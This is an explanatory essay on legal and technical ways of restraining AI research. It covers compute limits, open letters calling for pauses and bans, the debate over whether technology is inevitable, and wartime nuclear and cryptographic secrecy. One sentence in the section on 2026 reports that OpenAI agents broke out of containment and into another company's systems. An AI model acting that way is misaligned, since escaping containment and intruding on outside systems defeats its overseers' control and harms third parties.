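# Can AI research be restrained? Legal and technical controls, and the case for and against censoring science

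## What would it mean to control the direction of AI research?

Controlling the direction of AI research means using law, secrecy, money or technical limits to influence what people learn about building artificial intelligence, and in what order. Governments already do this in some other fields, for instance by classifying nuclear weapon designs and attaching safety conditions to grants for work on dangerous pathogens. Since about 2000, a growing number of scientists and campaigners have proposed similar or much stronger measures for AI, because they think future systems could escape human control or give enormous destructive power to whoever holds them. Opponents reply that the discoveries would be made anyway in another laboratory or country, and some add that nobody should want to stop them.

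A research restriction is any rule that limits which questions people may investigate, which experiments they may run or which results they may publish. Many proposals that newspapers describe as "banning AI research" would leave most research unrestricted and regulate some other step between an idea and a product.

### From an idea to a product

Suppose a team finds a training method that makes language models far better at long plans. Finding the method is research, and posting the paper or the code is publication. If a company then spends months using the method to train a commercial system, that is development, and releasing the system to customers is deployment. A rule can restrict any one of these without restricting the others. A requirement for official approval before sale would still let the team discover and publish whatever it likes. A secrecy order would let the work continue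 but keep outsiders from seeing it. Blocking publication because of a result's content is censorship of science, whether the state, a journal or the scientists themselves do it.

AI fits this scheme less neatly than medicine, where a drug takes years to get from the chemist to the pharmacy and passes through separate institutions on the way. Some questions about very large models cannot be answered without training one, so a limit on big training runs also restricts research, even if the law mentions only development. When a company releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, it publishes and deploys in one step and cannot take the model back. A company can also use an unreleased model internally to write code for the next one, and a rule that applies only at public release would not cover that use.

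Controlling the direction of AI research means changing which discoveries arrive first, rather than delaying all of them. Doing this deliberately, by speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones, is usually called differential technological development. A field's direction can also change without any prohibition. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives an example from AI in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Early work on neural networks, the approach behind today's systems, may have lost decades because funding and hardware already favored a rival approach that programmed computers with explicit symbols and rules.

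Maas also distinguishes delay from restraint, which he defines as withholding a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. Campaigners disagree about which of the two they need. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, dismissed slowing down as useless against the threat he fears and demanded a worldwide ban. His position follows if the danger is superintelligence itself and nobody uses the extra time to make it safer, but delay has some value if safety researchers can use that time.

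### Three inputs and six kinds of control

Progress in AI comes from compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running a model, and engineers count it in operations (FLOP) or in chips. A common rule of thumb for a standard language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. Data means the text, code, images and human ratings a model learns from, and increasingly also material that other models generate. Algorithms are the methods: the model's design and the procedure for training it.

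The formula has no term for the quality of the method, which is a problem for regulators because algorithmic progress lets the same compute produce a more capable model. If a law caps training at 10²⁵ operations and researchers then halve the compute needed for a given result, developers can legally train a model that would once have taken 2 × 10²⁵ operations. After three such halvings, they can legally train one that would once have taken eight times the limit.

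The main kinds of control act on these inputs quite differently.

| Control | How it works | Input it mainly acts on | Stage it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | A law forbids an activity and sets penalties | The combination of all three in a forbidden kind of system | Usually development; in principle research |
| Licensing | A developer needs permission before going ahead | Often compute, since a regulator can write the trigger as a number of operations | Development or deployment |
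| Classification | The state makes results secret | Algorithms | Publication |
| Funding | A funder starts, stops or redirects money | All three | Research |
| Limits on hardware | A government restricts who may buy or use advanced chips | Compute | Development, and any research that needs large experiments |
| Self-restraint | Researchers or companies hold back by choice | Any | Any |

Data hardly figures here. Copyright and privacy law affect it, but few people propose it as the main lever for restraining AI.

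Compute is the only input to AI research with a physical form. Chips come out of factories, fill buildings and draw electricity, so inspectors can count them. The training of large systems is therefore the easiest thing to police. Restricting research itself is much harder, because the knowledge of how to train those systems can be kept in a file or in somebody's head. Researchers also need chips to test new methods, so a shortage slows testing, but how much it slows the discovery of better methods is disputed.

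A state can strongly influence the direction of research through funding while it is the main customer. Maas gives the example of DARPA, the US defence research agency, which in the early 1990s dropped the Strategic Computing Initiative, its ten-year effort to build "machines that think", and moved the money to more practical computing. State funding has less influence when private companies pay for the most capable models themselves.

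### Calls for restraint, 2000 to 2025

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early case for restricting knowledge itself. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) is about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, including intelligent machines. Joy feared these technologies because, unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism or robot could keep copying itself. He also thought they would need no rare materials or large facilities, so small groups could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. He rejected the idea of building defences because he expected them to come too late or to be as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He instead called for relinquishment, which meant deliberately giving up technologies judged too dangerous, by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge."

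Joy modeled his proposal on the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons and on the international conventions on biological and chemical weapons that followed. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for technologies with large commercial markets, and said that it would mean giving up privacy and trade secrets. He also asked scientists to adopt something like a Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it. His proposal goes further than its precedent, because the biological weapons treaty forbids states to develop and stockpile weapons, while biologists went on studying the pathogens.

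One of Joy's premises, that the technologies he feared would require only knowledge, has held up badly for AI so far. "Ideas can't be put back in a box," he wrote, and contrasted them with uranium, which somebody has to mine and refine. But frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have needed a physical input somewhat like uranium as well as ideas, because training one takes a very large facility with tens of thousands of specialised chips or more.

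Joy's proposal soon drew an objection on principle. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, by a founder of the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*, placed Joy in a "centuries-old procession of theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" hostile to the pursuit of knowledge. The language is heated, but the charge addresses what Joy proposed. It fits the later campaigns much less well, because they shifted their focus from knowledge to particular systems.

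*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce.

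The open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" addressed both the speed and the direction of research. The signatories said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and they wanted research to shift towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. They also asked for official tracking of large pools of computing power. They did not say how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, and Fortune (2023) noted that they had not explained how anyone would verify a pause. The letter has 31,810 signatures, but the pause did not happen.

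The Future of Life Institute followed with a shorter and much more ambitious text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should lift only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports going ahead. A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

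The institute claimed more than 15,000 signatures on launch day, and its website now lists 134,015. The statement's own site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but the larger number is probably more recent. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as early signatories, alongside Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

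Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement sets no end date and does not restrict today's models. A company could train the next several generations of its products and still comply, provided none of them was superintelligent. That makes the demand easier to support but harder to turn into a rule, since nobody can say beforehand which training run would produce superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, said it was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a little generous, since the text contains the word "prohibition", but he is right that the prohibition is conditional. The meaning of "superintelligence" has also become less clear. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", according to an Associated Press report in the Los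 Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Under that usage, a ban on superintelligence would be indistinguishable from a ban on AI.

### The case for assuming that research continues

Sceptics argue that competition makes AI research hard to restrain. A company or country that stops gives up large commercial and military gains and leaves the field to rivals who may be less careful. Universal agreement would remove that problem, but states would have to negotiate, monitor and enforce it for a technology that changes fast and has both civilian and military uses. Until they can, a restriction binds only those who obey it, and the work moves to wherever the rules are weakest. A government that relies on such a restriction wastes its effort and is unprepared for the research that continues. Sceptics therefore think governments should assume research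 will continue and fund safety work, defences and institutions that can cope with the results.

Maas thinks the first half of this argument is too pessimistic, but he presents it fairly and concedes a good deal to it. Restraint came more easily in the past when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products during that time, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. He finds these features weak or missing in AI. I think the first difference hurts the prospects for voluntary restraint most, because AI companies can sell each model while developing the next.

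A blunter version appeared three days after the superintelligence statement. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues that a Western ban would leave the field to China, rogue states and criminals, and that the only protection against a bad superintelligence is a good one. It relies heavily on the failure of the 2023 pause, but that pause was a voluntary request with no penalty behind it, so its failure is weak evidence about what a law would do. The column also attacks a ban on superintelligence "research", whereas the statement refers to development. Its author regards the creation of superintelligent "mind children" as a cosmic duty and would oppose even a ban that worked perfectly, so his claim that restriction cannot succeed needs support that doesn't depend on that belief.

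Other critics doubt the danger itself, an objection that would stand even if a ban were easy to enforce. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* reports that the AI scientist Yann LeCun attributes recent security incidents to engineering failures. He did not sign the scientists' October 2026 appeal for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks.

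In 2026 the argument spread from open letters to the companies and the legislatures. In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. That summer OpenAI agents broke out of containment and into another company's systems, and some developers paused parts of their work. In September British and American legislators introduced bills against superintelligence, including the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Trump resisted new controls, and opponents of a slowdown cited China. Then Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that superintelligence was arriving. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he also urged the industry to stop assuming that it was inevitable.

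## Would AI advance whatever anyone decided?

The argument that AI progress is inevitable contains four claims, which its supporters often run together:

1. Somebody will eventually make the discovery.
2. It will come soon, whatever governments and laboratories decide.
3. A restriction changes only who makes it.
4. Restricting the research is therefore pointless, or even harmful.

Each claim needs different evidence. A discovery will be made eventually if it is possible and somebody keeps trying. The claim that it will come soon regardless needs evidence of how fast research moves after most researchers have stopped. For a restriction to change only who makes the discovery, the people who carry on must make up for everyone who quits. That restriction is pointless can't be shown from the history of inventions alone, because it depends on what a delay is worth.

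### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He called this the technological completion conjecture. He compared research to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour determines which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring. A neglected capability gets easier to reach as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort is enough.

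The conjecture does not specify when any capability will arrive. Bostrom accepted that funding one line of research over another could bring some capabilities sooner, and that the order in which technologies arrive could change their effects. He noted that his account of technology is also compatible with the view that, if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time, or there might be only a slow trickle of inventions. He also pointed out that people who obtain a capability need not use it.

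Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though the rest of science continues. A permanent ban on superintelligence would aim for the second outcome. It is therefore circular to cite the conjecture as proof that such a ban must fail, since a ban that held forever would make the conjecture false.

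Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, dealt with a more pedantic objection, that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He called this uninteresting, because what matters is whether an advanced civilisation could get a significant capability if somebody wanted it. His examples show how long that can take. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg added that Babbage's contemporaries could probably have made the parts precisely enough, so a lack of technical knowledge does not explain the delay of some 170 years.

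Sandberg also argued, as sceptics of restriction rarely do, that if every possible technology will arrive and some of them could end civilisation, people have a good reason to try to stop the conjecture from coming true. He was not hopeful, because he expected that if the conjecture was even roughly right, somebody would develop any deadly technology that was cheap and easy to hide, regardless of the law.

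### Discoveries made more than once

Most of the evidence that discoveries come quickly is about simultaneous discovery, in which people working independently find the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to smelt aluminium by dissolving its oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and passing an electric current through the mixture. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had the process that year.

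Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions with several independent inventors. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one person. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cited surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all of which two or more teams had invented at nearly the same time. He added that many of the exceptions began with an accident or a mistake in an experiment. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable*, cited independent invention, similar sequences of technology on continents that had little contact, and measurable trends such as Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. He thought these trends had held steady when people tried to shift them, but admitted that a real proof would require rerunning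 history.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. A research restriction leaves the existing knowledge in place but reduces the number of investigators. Lists of discoveries made independently by more than one person therefore show how quickly results come in fields where many people are free to look for them, but they are poor evidence about a field that most people have had to leave.

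The lists have another weakness, which is that they contain only the hits. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed attempts to count twins among all the discoveries in a field, and the rates turned out to be low. In a survey of 1,947 academics in 1966, Hagstrom found that 63% had lost a race to publish at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% had already lost it on their current project. Assuming that people were on average halfway through, Clancy put the risk at about 2.5% per project. Hill and Stein found a similar figure in structural biology, where scientists deposit their models of proteins in a shared databank before publication, so that later researchers can see who was working on the same thing. There, 2.9% of proteins had independent discoverers. For American patents the rate was far lower: 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, against 6.3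 million successful applications. (Counting is harder than it sounds, because, as INSEAD Knowledge notes, social scientists have argued for decades about when two ideas count as the same.)

Clancy then asked whether somebody else would publish an idea that a scientist drops. If a typical dropped idea has a 2% chance of being published in any year, the chance that nobody publishes it in 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. At 3% a year, it is 54%.

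Typical ideas are a bad guide to important ones, though. Hill and Stein also found that scientists concentrate on proteins that look likely to matter, and the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years falls to 12%. The 10% is Clancy's assumption, but the yearly chance is surely higher for important ideas than for typical ones.

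Wars have occasionally separated scientists for long enough to test this. After the First World War began, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the two camps' research topics diverged. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that had few American specialists, even though American mathematicians were numerous and free to work on whatever they liked. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on similar problems. Clancy concluded that the main trunk of knowledge is robust but "the positions of the branches and twigs are not."

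General-purpose AI is part of the trunk now, since many of the world's richest companies are looking for ways to improve it. A particular training method may be a twig. Clancy thought the most fragile discoveries were those nobody expects to be important, because few people look for them. A restriction could delay such an idea for a long time, but regulators would have no reason to restrict something that looks unimportant. Sandberg made a similar point with the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people seldom understand a technology's effects when they could influence it most.

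### The Mechanize essay and its critics

The boldest recent version of the inevitability argument came from Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. According to Fortune, its founders came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compared humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers in its way. They expected that, whatever anyone chose, humanity would develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", including AI agents that replace human workers entirely.

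Those who argued that AI would advance whatever anyone decided cited cases where people independently discovered the same thing, such as the process for smelting aluminium. They also cited similarities between societies that had no contact with one another. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, he found irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero, tax bureaucracies and a standing army. Their other evidence was failed attempts to suppress technology, such as the American effort to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

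Barnett and colleagues narrowed the claim to account for apparent exceptions. They argued that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. In their view, governments could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, and human cloning, which has not happened, would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They expected AI to bring such rapid economic growth that any nation that did without it would soon fall far behind.

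Their only evidence about the speed of AI itself concerns GPT-4. They inferred from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Two years is quick, but the computing power existed because customers had chosen to buy the chips, and OpenAI had chosen to spend its money on a very large model. The example shows how fast a capability can follow when companies are already investing heavily, and a restriction would be meant to change that investment.

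Despite their paper's title, Barnett and colleagues also conceded that delaying a technology or regulating its use "may be possible", and said that the real choice was whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. They urged readers to hasten it, and ended with a job advertisement for software engineers. This makes sense only if human decisions affect when automation arrives, so even these determinists do not really hold that AI will come soon whatever people decide.

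In *Technocalvinism*, Drago named their position after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born which of them will be saved. He defines a technocalvinist as someone who thinks that the course of technology is fixed and that nobody is to blame for advancing it. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to serve individual users, so he too has a commercial stake in the dispute.

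He collected cases in which people had the ingredients for a technology and did not develop or keep it. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Incas loaded cargo onto llamas and built no carts. Greek craftsmen made a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything comparable until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. These examples are evidence against the idea that invention quickly follows once the prerequisites exist. They are much weaker evidence against eventual discovery, since carts later reached Mexico and chemists worked out the concrete. They also come from societies with nothing like modern research budgets, so they are a poor guide to how long anyone would neglect AI.

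Drago's better objection was that the theory is unfalsifiable. If people fail to develop something, Barnett and colleagues can reply that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. This is a fair criticism of how they treat history, because they judge each technology's usefulness after knowing what happened to it. It doesn't quite work against their prediction about AI, because they have said in advance that AI offers a decisive advantage. A halt of several decades would prove them wrong.

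Drago also argued that a few unforced decisions produced the present AI boom. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although secrecy would probably have been more profitable. OpenAI started as a non-profit on donated money, and he wrote that most people there did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. He thought such choices had brought general AI decades closer. That is a guess that depends on how soon another laboratory would have done the same things, which he did not estimate. His evidence about talent is more useful. Few people can advance the most capable systems, and he cited a report that Meta offered a single researcher a billion dollars and was turned down. If progress depends on so few people, their decisions matter more than one would expect from the number of AI researchers in the world.

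Other critics extend the argument from contingency to individuals in general, often citing Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and may have prevented a nuclear war. Petrov's decision concerned the use of weapons that already existed, so it illustrates how much one person can affect what a technology does to the world, but it isn't evidence about whether one person can keep a technology from appearing.

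A determinist can accept nearly all of this. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, agreed that technology shapes societies and that AI would advance, but thought that how it advanced mattered enormously. The United States, Canada and India were all going to leave British rule eventually, but Canada did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller did not want to stop American AI progress unilaterally, and took into account the lives that would be lost if progress were slower. But Keller argued that anyone who speeds AI up leaves society less time to prepare, and should defend that choice openly instead of saying that AI would have advanced anyway.

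### How long would a restriction delay a discovery?

A simple model shows how a discovery can be certain in the long run and still depend heavily on what people decide. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that 100 independent groups are looking for the same discovery, and that each has a constant 2% chance per year of making it. The average wait until one of them succeeds is

average wait = 1 ÷ (number of groups × yearly chance per group)

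which gives 1 ÷ (100 × 0.02), or half a year. If 90 groups stop, the wait becomes 1 ÷ (10 × 0.02), or five years.

| Groups still working | Average wait | Chance of discovery within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 months | over 99% |
| 50 | 1 year | 99% |
| 10 | 5 years | 63% |
| 1 | 50 years | 10% |
| 0 | no discovery | 0% |

As long as one group continues, somebody eventually makes the discovery, as Bostrom's conjecture implies. The wait ranges from six months to 50 years, depending on how many groups continue. Stopping the first 50 groups delays the discovery by only six months, while reducing the last ten to one delays it by 45 years. A partial restriction therefore causes much less delay than the share of groups it stops would suggest, and most of the delay comes from stopping the groups that are hardest to persuade.

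Real groups differ in strength. Suppose the ten strongest hold nine tenths of the combined chance. If the other 90 stop, the average wait rises from six months to less than seven. If the ten strongest stop and the 90 continue, it rises to five years. AI research is probably closer to this case than to one with equal groups, because few organisations can afford the largest training runs. A rule that reached all the leading companies could delay a great deal even if thousands of small teams ignored it, but it might delay very little if it missed one or two of the leaders.

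The model also assumes the groups never read each other's papers. In practice, each group's chances depend partly on what the others publish, so the remaining ten would probably work more slowly than before, and the wait would exceed five years. But they would start with everything the other 90 had already published, and could hire some of their staff.

A law that forbids one training method may delay a capability only slightly, because research groups may be able to switch to another method that works almost as well. A limit on the capability itself would avoid this problem, but it is harder to write.

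The yearly chance may not stay at 2% either. Chips get cheaper and neighbouring fields advance, so an idea that is hard today may be easy in ten years. If each group's chance doubled every two years, the ten groups would wait about two and a half years on average instead of five. Needing more discoveries lengthens the wait. If a capability needs five discoveries in sequence, and each group's yearly chance stays at 2% for each one, 100 groups take two and a half years on average and ten groups take 25.

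Nobody knows the real values for any important AI capability, so the model cannot predict how long a particular law would delay one. It does show that a discovery will not always come soon despite a restriction. That happens only if the groups still working are strong enough to keep the combined chance of discovery high, and anyone who expects this would have to show it for each proposed restriction.

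### Would the delay be worth anything?

The claim that a restriction changes only who makes the discovery fails for the same reason, but it does point to a serious risk. If one country has 50 of the 100 equal groups and forbids them all to continue, the average wait rises from six months to a year, and the country's chance of being first falls from 50% to zero. If all the groups are equally careless, the country gains six months with no loss of safety. But if its government believes that a foreign discoverer would be much more dangerous, the delay is not nearly worth the added danger. Rivalry between states therefore matters a great deal to the case for a ban.

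Even a long delay is useful only if protective work gets done in the meantime. Sandberg thought that if people had developed vaccines or antibiotics before they began long sea voyages, the same contact between continents would not have caused massive pandemics in the New World. A restriction on AI research would gain little if it slowed safety research as much as everything else, and would do harm if it slowed safety research more.

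One can also argue that restricting AI does harm by delaying its benefits. Barnett and colleagues expected full automation to bring great material abundance and medical cures that would extend billions of lives, so every year of delay would be a great loss. If they are right about the benefits and the dangers are small, restriction is a mistake. But their argument depends on AI turning out well, which they supported with a short list of hopes, and it would be just as strong if AI were not inevitable.

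Of the four claims, only eventual discovery holds up, as a plausible conjecture that assumes research continues. It is more convincing for AI than for most technologies because so many people want what AI could do. Eventual discovery would not by itself make restriction pointless. But restriction may still be harmful, most obviously when it stops the more careful developers and leaves a strong, careless one at work.

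## Has secrecy ever stopped a science from spreading?

Governments and scientists have kept important results secret for years, but in the two best-documented cases, nuclear physics and cryptography, the knowledge eventually reached the people they wanted to keep it from. While a result is secret, those with access can keep working with it, and everyone else has to rediscover it, steal it or do without. The length of the delay depends on how hard the result is to rediscover and whether someone who knows it can use it.

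### The physicists' pact of 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. In a chain reaction, a neutron strikes an atomic nucleus and releases energy and more neutrons, which strike other nuclei and repeat the process. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind then.

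Szilard tried again in early 1939, after the discovery that neutrons could split uranium. Under the new plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia University, had answered Szilard's first suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!", but he agreed to go along with the majority. Prominent British physicists promised support.

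Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They doubted everybody would keep to the agreement, and feared that if others published first they would lose the money they needed for work on nuclear power. They had also seen an American news report that wrongly implied the key result was already public. In April 1939 they published an estimate that each split nucleus released three or four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart credits the paper with prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

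Only two groups in the world, Joliot's and the one at Columbia, were then doing the crucial experiment, so a voluntary agreement was about as easy to reach as it could be, but it still failed because one group refused.

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while Americans largely carried on. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper, in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor could probably work. He wanted the US government's uranium committee to organise secrecy more widely, but an admiral only suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

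In the summer of 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Two Berkeley physicists then published the first step of the same process because they had not seen its connection with fission. After protests, including some from Britain, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on uranium before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled the publication of American fission research, with no government involvement. The historian Spencer Weart concluded that late secrecy could be far better than none. It protected some valuable results, but the German programme had started more than a year earlier.

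### The graphite measurement

The most famous result the Americans withheld concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper. Their senior colleague George Pegram finally asked Fermi to comply.

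In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption in graphite than the Americans had, and the German program then relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thought publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war. The story is still popular with people who favor restricting research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of possible American controls on AI, quotes a version of it.

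Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron. One of Bothe's colleagues had calculated that a reactor would need a moderator with an absorption cross section below 7.8 millibarns. After correction, the value for Bothe's graphite was about 7.7, compared with 4.1 to 5.5 for the American graphites. His graphite contained far more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Bothe had missed the boron, but he was right that his graphite was a poor moderator.

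Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron a few months later. But in February 1942 the German army concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany also had little coke, the raw material for graphite, to spare from steelmaking. The Americans had an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania and the highest production priority of the war. Park and colleagues therefore see the German choice as a rational response to shortages.

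Secrecy may have made some difference. The American figure, which Fermi probably reached by a lucky error, was close to the true value for pure carbon. If the Germans had seen it, they might have looked for better graphite in 1940, before their shortages got worse. But they would still have needed the coke, so the case is poor evidence that hiding one number can stop a weapons programme.

### Born secret

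The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 revealed that an atomic bomb worked, which was the most useful fact of all. The following year Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a category called restricted data. It covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the US government tried to use the rule against the magazine *The Progressive*, but the case ended before a higher court could decide whether the rule was constitutional.

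The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, had passed detailed information about it to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet device closely followed the American design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Soviet physicists already understood fission well in 1940. The Franck Report, written by scientists on the American project in June 1945, warned that the Soviet Union could catch up within a few years whatever the United States tried to conceal. Perfect secrecy would probably have extended the American monopoly to the early 1950s.

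Mark and Scher suggest that the Act may have helped indirectly, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and nobody has reported a terrorist group with one. Secrecy may well have contributed, but treaties, alliances and the difficulty of making fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes) also held countries back. We cannot separate these causes by counting nuclear states.

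### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began testing how much protection the secrecy of bomb designs still gave. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Livermore asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible bomb using only public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The managers let them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that an expert's facial expression couldn't reveal that they were on the right track.

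The project took about three years. Afterwards an experienced weapons designer told Dobson that the device would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. Although everything in the design came from open literature, the born-secret rule made it classified as they worked, and they needed security clearances to see their own results.

The physicists had some advantages that a small country might lack. Livermore gave them computing support, and its staff ranked all three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of literature on explosives and reactors that the wartime scientists never had. By 1967, much of what had been secret in 1945 was therefore either public or easy to work out.

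But nobody built their bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Weekly Document 8* (2012) that a paper design is very far from producing the fissile material, making the parts and assembling them without getting killed. The project estimated that the plants for the fissile material would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year, and need a staff of several hundred. James Frank, who edited the report, also doubted that stolen blueprints would be enough, because much of the skill comes from practice and from working with experienced people. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about the basic design no longer protected much. It is only weak evidence about how many countries could have made a weapon, because most of the cost was in materials, which could not be obtained through library research.

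### Inventing public-key cryptography twice

Cryptographers have a better reason for secrecy than most scientists. James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, called cryptography "a most unusual science" in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* because it is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. He and two GCHQ colleagues, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, invented what is now called public-key cryptography.

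Before this invention, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In a public-key system, each person has a pair of mathematically linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. This lets strangers communicate securely over an open network, as when an online shopper sends a card number to a shop.

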